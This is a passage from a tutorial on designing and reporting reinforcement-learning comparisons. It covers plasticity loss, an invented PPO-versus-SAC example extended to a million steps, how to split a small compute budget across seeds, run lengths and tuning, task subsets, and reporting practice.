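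A plateau could still come from lost plasticity even if one remedy doesn't help. The causes of plasticity loss are still uncertain. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, concludes that researchers can't yet predict which environments will trigger severe cases, and recommends trying general methods first, such as layer normalization. But Dohare and colleagues found that popular normalization methods made the problem worse in their experiments, and Bordne and Biedenkapp got better results under noisy observations from resets alone than from resets with layer normalization.

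Exploration and plasticity also affect each other. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, found that the amount of randomness in PPO's actions significantly affects how much plasticity the network loses. An improvement after changing the exploration setting therefore doesn't prove that the agent had merely failed to find the reward, because the change may also have reduced plasticity loss.

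### Plasticity and forgetting in language models

Developers usually train a language model to imitate example answers before starting reinforcement learning. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) found that models with too much of this imitation training often improve little during reinforcement learning, because they have become overconfident and hard to change. Moving their weights partway back toward the original model and resetting selected units restored much of their ability to learn. Someone who compares two algorithms starting from such a model might conclude that neither can improve the model much. Repeating the comparison from an earlier checkpoint of the imitation training would test that conclusion.

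Larger models may only postpone plasticity loss. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) studied ordinary training on text and found that larger models could train on more text before losing plasticity. But the amount of text grew more slowly than the number of parameters, so scale alone is an inefficient solution.

Forgetting can also hold scores down. According to *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026), long reinforcement learning can overwrite skills a model has learned, even when the set of training problems is fixed and their order is random. Training again on past successful answers reduced this forgetting. A flat average score may therefore hide gains on some problems and losses on others. A researcher can check for this by tracking each problem separately.

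### PPO and SAC after a million steps

The invented comparison from the first section stopped three PPO runs and three SAC runs after 100,000 steps. Suppose the researcher used constant learning rates and saved all six agents, including SAC's replay memory, so the runs can continue to a million steps. The two continuations described next have the same SAC results but different PPO results.

| Environment steps | SAC | PPO, first continuation | PPO, second continuation |
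|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 700, 1,000, 1,300 | 150, 300, 450 | 150, 300, 450 |
| 300,000 | 1,200, 1,350, 1,500 | 600, 750, 900 | 250, 350, 450 |
| 600,000 | 1,350, 1,450, 1,550 | 1,000, 1,150, 1,300 | 300, 350, 400 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,400, 1,500, 1,600 | 1,350, 1,450, 1,550 | 300, 350, 400 |

In the first continuation, PPO was undertrained. Its mean rose from 300 to 1,450, and SAC's lead shrank from 700 points to 50. The 95% interval for SAC's remaining lead, from Welch's test, is about −180 to 280 points, so either algorithm could be ahead. Over the last 400,000 steps, PPO gained 75 points per 100,000 steps and SAC gained 12.5. PPO may soon overtake SAC or level off first.

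The researcher can conclude that most of the original gap arose because SAC learns faster. SAC still scores higher after 100,000 steps, subject to the uncertainty of having only three runs per algorithm. The claim that PPO can't learn this task is wrong, and the data don't show which algorithm would score higher with enough training.

In the second continuation, PPO's mean stays at 350 from 300,000 steps onward, and all three runs end close together. SAC leads by 1,150 points, with an interval of about 940 to 1,360. Stopping at 100,000 steps doesn't explain the gap, since another 900,000 steps raised PPO's mean by only 50 points. The researcher can conclude that this version of PPO performs far worse than SAC on this task at budgets up to a million steps.

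Before blaming the algorithm itself, the researcher has to rule out other causes. The program should match published PPO scores on a similar task, and the result should stay near 350 across several learning rates and amounts of exploration. Training on an easier version of the task would help rule out failed exploration, and refreshing the network would help rule out lost plasticity.

PPO should also get a much longer run, because a million steps isn't many for it. With the fast simulator and the update times assumed earlier, PPO could take about 23 million steps in the time SAC needs for a million. If PPO still scores about 350 after that, and the other tests change nothing, the best explanation is that it fails on this task. That conclusion would apply only to the settings tried and to runs of up to 23 million steps.

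## Dividing a small compute allowance

More seeds, better tuning and longer runs all make a comparison more informative, but they use the same compute. If every step costs about the same, the total in environment steps is

cost = algorithms × tasks × settings × seeds × steps per run.

With a fixed allowance, a researcher who doubles one factor has to halve another.

### Three ways to spend 60 million steps

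Suppose a researcher has 60 million steps to compare two algorithms on one task, with the settings already chosen. Turning the earlier power formula around gives the smallest effect size that n runs per algorithm can detect with 80% power:

ε ≈ √(15.7/n).

| Seeds per algorithm | Steps per run | Smallest detectable effect | What the design is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 million | 0.7 standard deviations | showing which algorithm is better after 1 million steps |
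| 10 | 3 million | 1.3 | showing a large difference after 3 million steps |
| 3 | 10 million | 2.3 | seeing whether the algorithms keep improving, level off or collapse |

The formula is too optimistic for three seeds, where an exact calculation for the t-test gives about 3.1.

Three long runs may detect differences better than their small number suggests, because the spread between seeds can shrink as training continues. If the spread fell from 200 points after 1 million steps to 60 after 10 million, 30 short runs could detect a gap of about 145 points, and three long runs could detect a gap of about 185. But researchers can't count on the spread shrinking, and three runs can easily miss a common kind of failure.

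The choice depends mainly on the claim the comparison is meant to support. Thirty runs of 1 million steps are best for someone who will never train for longer, but they reveal little about how well the algorithms would eventually perform. Ten runs of 3 million steps make sense if earlier work suggests that both algorithms level off by then.

Tuning uses part of the same allowance. Trying four settings for each of two algorithms, with three seeds per setting and 1 million steps per seed, takes 24 million steps. That leaves 18 fresh seeds per algorithm instead of 30, and the smallest detectable effect rises from 0.7 to 0.9.

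This is often a good trade. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) studied algorithms that learn from fixed data sets, by reinforcement learning or imitation. Scores varied more between settings than between seeds for 92% of the combinations of algorithm and data set, partly because a broad search includes many bad settings. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal, so extra seeds become about as important as extra settings once a researcher has ruled out the bad ones. Omi and colleagues recommend 25 to 50 trials as a compromise. Here, 25 settings per algorithm with one seed each would already take 50 million of the 60 million steps.

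### Many short runs and a few long ones

A staged design compares two algorithms precisely early in training and also shows how a few runs develop later. The researcher trains 20 seeds of each algorithm for 1 million steps, which takes 40 million steps in total. Two randomly chosen runs of each algorithm then continue to 5 million steps. These four runs need another 4 million steps each, bringing the total to 56 million. The researcher could use the remaining 4 million for a few runs on a task with published learning curves, to check for bugs.

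The 20 short runs can detect a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. If the difference is very large, a sequential test such as AdaStop may complete the early comparison with fewer runs, leaving more steps for the long runs.

The continued runs show whether either algorithm was still improving when the short runs stopped. If both PPO runs nearly catch up with SAC, as in the first continuation described earlier, most of the early gap came from SAC learning faster. If all four curves are flat from 1 million steps onward, the early ranking is more likely to last. Two runs per algorithm are far too few to measure a modest gap at 5 million steps, and there is a 49% chance that neither run would show a failure that affects 30% of seeds.

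Continuing only the best runs would distort the result. With normally distributed scores, the best two of 20 runs average about 1.64 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose the standard deviation is 100 points at both budgets, and the correlation between a run's early and late scores is 0.5. The best two would start 164 points above the average run and end 82 points above it, so they would overstate the algorithm's score at 5 million steps by 82 points and understate its improvement by the same amount. On a task like pendulum-swingup, continuing only the best two would also leave out PPO's failed runs.

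The easiest safeguard is to decide before training that seeds 1 and 2 will continue. The researcher also has to save everything the agents need to resume and use a learning-rate schedule that doesn't end at 1 million steps.

The short runs can then correct for long-run seeds that happen to be unusually strong or weak. If seeds 1 and 2 averaged 350 after 1 million steps and 900 after 5 million, they gained 550 points. If all 20 seeds averaged 300 after 1 million steps, a reasonable estimate of their average after 5 million is 850. This assumes that weak and strong runs gain about the same amount, which is false if the weak runs have stopped improving.

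### Stopping weak settings early

Successive halving saves compute on tuning. As *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) describes it, every setting first gets a small budget. The best fraction, often half, then continues to a larger one, and this repeats up to the maximum budget. With eight settings and one seed each, it could work like this:

| Settings still running | Trained up to | Additional steps |
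|---|---|---|
| 8 | 250,000 | 2 million |
| 4 | 500,000 | 1 million |
| 2 | 1 million | 1 million |
| 1 | 2 million | 1 million |

This takes 5 million steps instead of the 16 million needed to train all eight settings fully. With two algorithms and an allowance of 60 million steps, the researcher can run 12 fresh seeds of each in the final comparison instead of seven, which lowers the smallest detectable effect from 1.5 to 1.1.

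The method works only if settings rank similarly after short and long training. If the two crossing learning curves from the earlier example belonged to two settings of one algorithm, any cut before they cross would remove the setting that eventually performs better.

Successive halving can also bias a comparison between algorithms. If SAC's best settings improve quickly at first and PPO's improve slowly, it will keep SAC's and discard PPO's, even with equal tuning budgets. Putting both algorithms' settings into one pool is riskier still, because the first cut could remove PPO altogether.

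How often this happens depends on how often the curves cross. In supervised-learning experiments for *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves, successive halving almost always picked the best or second-best method from groups whose curves rarely crossed, but did so less often when crossings were common. *Hyperband* (2016), which repeats successive halving with several degrees of early stopping as a hedge, reports that the most aggressive version alone did better than the full procedure in all but two experiments. It describes aggressive stopping as generally safe for neural networks, but that experience comes from supervised learning, whereas in reinforcement learning a curve can stay flat for a long time and then jump.

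One remedy is to predict the rest of each curve. Lin, Mayoraz and colleagues (2025), in *Successive Halving with Learning Curve Prediction via Latent Kronecker Gaussian Processes*, tried this on models that predict clicks. The method did reasonably well, but its predictor first needed complete learning curves to train on, and the compute needed to produce them was better used on ordinary successive halving. Existing curves from earlier projects could make that extra compute unnecessary.

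Methods that change settings during training can have the same bias. In population-based training, many agents learn in parallel, and modified copies of the stronger ones regularly replace the weaker ones. According to *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021), the method tends to lower the learning rate too early because doing so raises performance immediately, even though it limits performance later.

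How researchers measure intermediate performance also matters. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) applied successive halving to 30 PPO runs on each of seven control tasks to find one good policy. PPO's performance often rises and falls during training. When they judged runs by each run's latest policy or by returns during training, the policy they selected on Walker2d typically achieved less than 75% of the possible improvement over the worst policy. Testing policies in separate episodes and keeping the best raised that figure to nearly 100%. This procedure discards seeds instead of settings, so the surviving runs don't show how well PPO does on average.

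A longer first round reduces the bias toward settings that learn quickly at the start. *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation* (2025) ran every setting of one compute-heavy baseline for 3 million steps and extended the best seven to 15 million, so every setting got at least a fifth of the full run. Another safeguard is to train one or two randomly chosen discarded settings to the end. If one of them beats the winner, the early rounds were probably too short.

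### Smaller tasks and fewer of them

In *Revisiting Rainbow*, Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020) estimated that training Rainbow five times on each of 57 Atari games takes about 34,200 GPU-hours. They asked whether researchers could have reached the original conclusions about Rainbow on much smaller tasks. They used four classic control problems, where a run takes under two hours on an ordinary processor, and five miniature Atari games, where a run takes 12 to 14 hours on a graphics card.

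On the small tasks, combining all of Rainbow's additions to DQN still gave the best agent overall, as it had on Atari. But learning the distribution of returns, which had helped on Atari, made DQN worse on some small tasks, and removing it from Rainbow sometimes improved the results. Small tasks may therefore be better suited to confirming large, general effects than to measuring what each component contributes.

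Small tasks also make it practical to do many runs. With ten runs on the control problems, the confidence intervals were too wide to support conclusions, so Obando-Ceron and Castro raised the number to 100. They then noticed that DQN did much better with a squared-error loss than with its usual loss, which gives less weight to large errors. When they tested this on 60 Atari games, the benefit depended on the optimizer. Squared error with Adam, a newer optimizer, clearly beat the original loss and optimizer, but with the original optimizer, the original loss tended to do better.

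A researcher can also keep the full-size tasks and use fewer of them. In *Atari-5*, Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022) used published scores of 62 algorithms to find the five games that best predict the median over the whole Atari benchmark. A weighted combination of the five, on a logarithmic scale, usually comes within about 10% of the true median with less than a tenth of the compute. The seven games in the original DQN paper give errors of about 39%, and the single game Name This Game predicts the median better than all seven together.

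An error of 10% is small when one algorithm scores twice as high as another, but not when their scores are close. IQN's median over the full benchmark was 237% of the human score and Rainbow's was 227%. The five games predict 215% for IQN and 225% for Rainbow, which reverses their order. No choice of games can avoid this problem entirely, because two algorithms that differ only on a game outside the subset will get equal scores.

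Becktepe and colleagues used a similar method to choose tasks for ranking hyperparameter settings. Five of 21 tasks were enough for PPO, five of 13 for DQN and four of eight for SAC. Rankings on these subsets had correlations of 0.92 to 0.95 with rankings on the full sets. The correlations stayed above 0.9 throughout training, which is encouraging for short runs. But some of the agreement is automatic, because the selected tasks are part of the full average and make up half of it for SAC. The researchers also warn that using fewer tasks can make results noisier.

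An unplanned subset is much less reliable. Omi and colleagues drew random subsets from 57 data sets for continuous control. The best algorithm on a subset differed from the best on all 57 in about 25% of subsets with 10 data sets, 21% with 15 and 15% with 20. By searching 8,000 subsets, they also found one that put BCQ first and another that favored Decision Transformer. Castro found that the ranking of DQN and Rainbow can change with the choice of Atari games. Researchers should therefore fix the subset before they see any results.

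A fast simulator avoids some of these compromises. Tomilin and colleagues' simulator ran at about 340,000 to 1 million steps per second on one graphics card, 25 to 180 times the peak speed of an older benchmark for safe reinforcement learning. They estimate that their full set of experiments takes two weeks instead of almost a year. At a million steps per second, simulating 60 million steps takes one minute, so time spent on updates becomes the main limit.

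Some of the saved time should go to tuning, because running more seeds with a poorly chosen setting can make a wrong ranking look more certain. On a task where the agent pushes a block to a goal, Tomilin and colleagues narrowed PPO's clipping range for the probability ratio from 1 ± 0.3 to 1 ± 0.1. The scores of three PPO-based methods rose from 25–34 to about 81, and all three overtook FOCOPS, the previous leader.

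### Explaining instead of ranking

Jordan and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers with limited compute should use less of it to rank algorithms. A ranking requires many runs and doesn't explain why the best algorithm won. They recommend more "scientific testing", meaning controlled experiments on how an algorithm works. Among 144 non-theoretical reinforcement-learning papers from a major 2022 conference, they found performance comparisons in 91% and scientific tests in 35%.

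In their main example, Jordan and colleagues tested whether exploration methods improve an agent's policy everywhere or only in places it often visits. The agent moves through a grid of four rooms. A goal ten steps from the start gives a reward of 5, and one 17 steps away gives 10. They tested two additions to a simple learning algorithm, separately and together. One adds a bonus of β/√n to the reward for an action the agent has tried n times in the same cell, where β sets the size of the bonus. The other starts more episodes in cells the agent has rarely visited.

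The grid is small enough to calculate the best achievable value v*(s) of every cell s. The researchers could therefore measure how far a policy with values v(s) was from the best one across the whole grid:

distance = √( Σ (v(s) − v*(s))² ).

Over 100 runs per method, both additions improved the policy in a larger part of the grid. Changing the starting cells helped most, and worked about as well as starting in a uniformly random cell. No method came close to the best values everywhere, possibly because the learning rate never decreased. Most of these results would not have shown up in a ranking by return from the usual starting cell.

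The experiment took little compute because the task was tiny, even though it used more seeds than most published rankings do. For large tasks where the budget allows only one full run, Jordan and colleagues suggest pausing training partway through, saving the agent, switching the exploration method, training briefly and measuring the effect. The researcher then restores the saved agent and tries another method. All methods start from the same agent, so differences between seeds don't obscure the comparison. But the result may apply only to that agent at that stage of training, and such brief training can't reveal effects that take a long time to appear.

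There is still a good case for ranking algorithms. Someone choosing a controller for a robot needs to know which algorithm works better on that robot, and by how much. An explanation from a small grid may also fail with a neural network, which can't just count visits to each cell. Jordan and colleagues themselves would keep benchmarks to check that an idea works outside controlled experiments. Ranking doesn't always require much compute either, since 30 runs per algorithm are enough to detect a moderately large difference on one task. With a small allowance, it makes sense to investigate the mechanism first on tasks that need little compute, then run one well-planned comparison on the task that matters.

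### What to report

Readers can judge a gap between two algorithms only if they know how the researcher produced it. A paper should report:

- The length of the runs and the reason for it. Castro gives the example of BBF, whose developers trained it beyond the 100,000-step limit to check that it kept improving.
- Every run's score and learning curve, including failures, and a confidence interval for the difference between the algorithms.
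- Environment steps, gradient updates and hours for each algorithm, along with the hardware.
- The number of settings tried for each algorithm, the training spent on them, any rule for stopping early, and whether the final scores come from fresh seeds.
- The tasks used for tuning and for evaluation, how the researcher chose them, and the results on each one.
- Whether the scores belong to the final policy or the best one found during training, how many episodes each evaluation used, and the discount factors in training and evaluation.
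- The code, software versions and complete settings.

For the staged design, the main result could read like this, with invented numbers: "After 1 million steps, SAC's mean return was 400 points higher than PPO's (95% interval 310 to 490, 20 seeds each). We continued seeds 1 and 2 of each algorithm to 5 million steps. Both PPO runs were still improving, so we make no claim about which algorithm would eventually reach the higher return."
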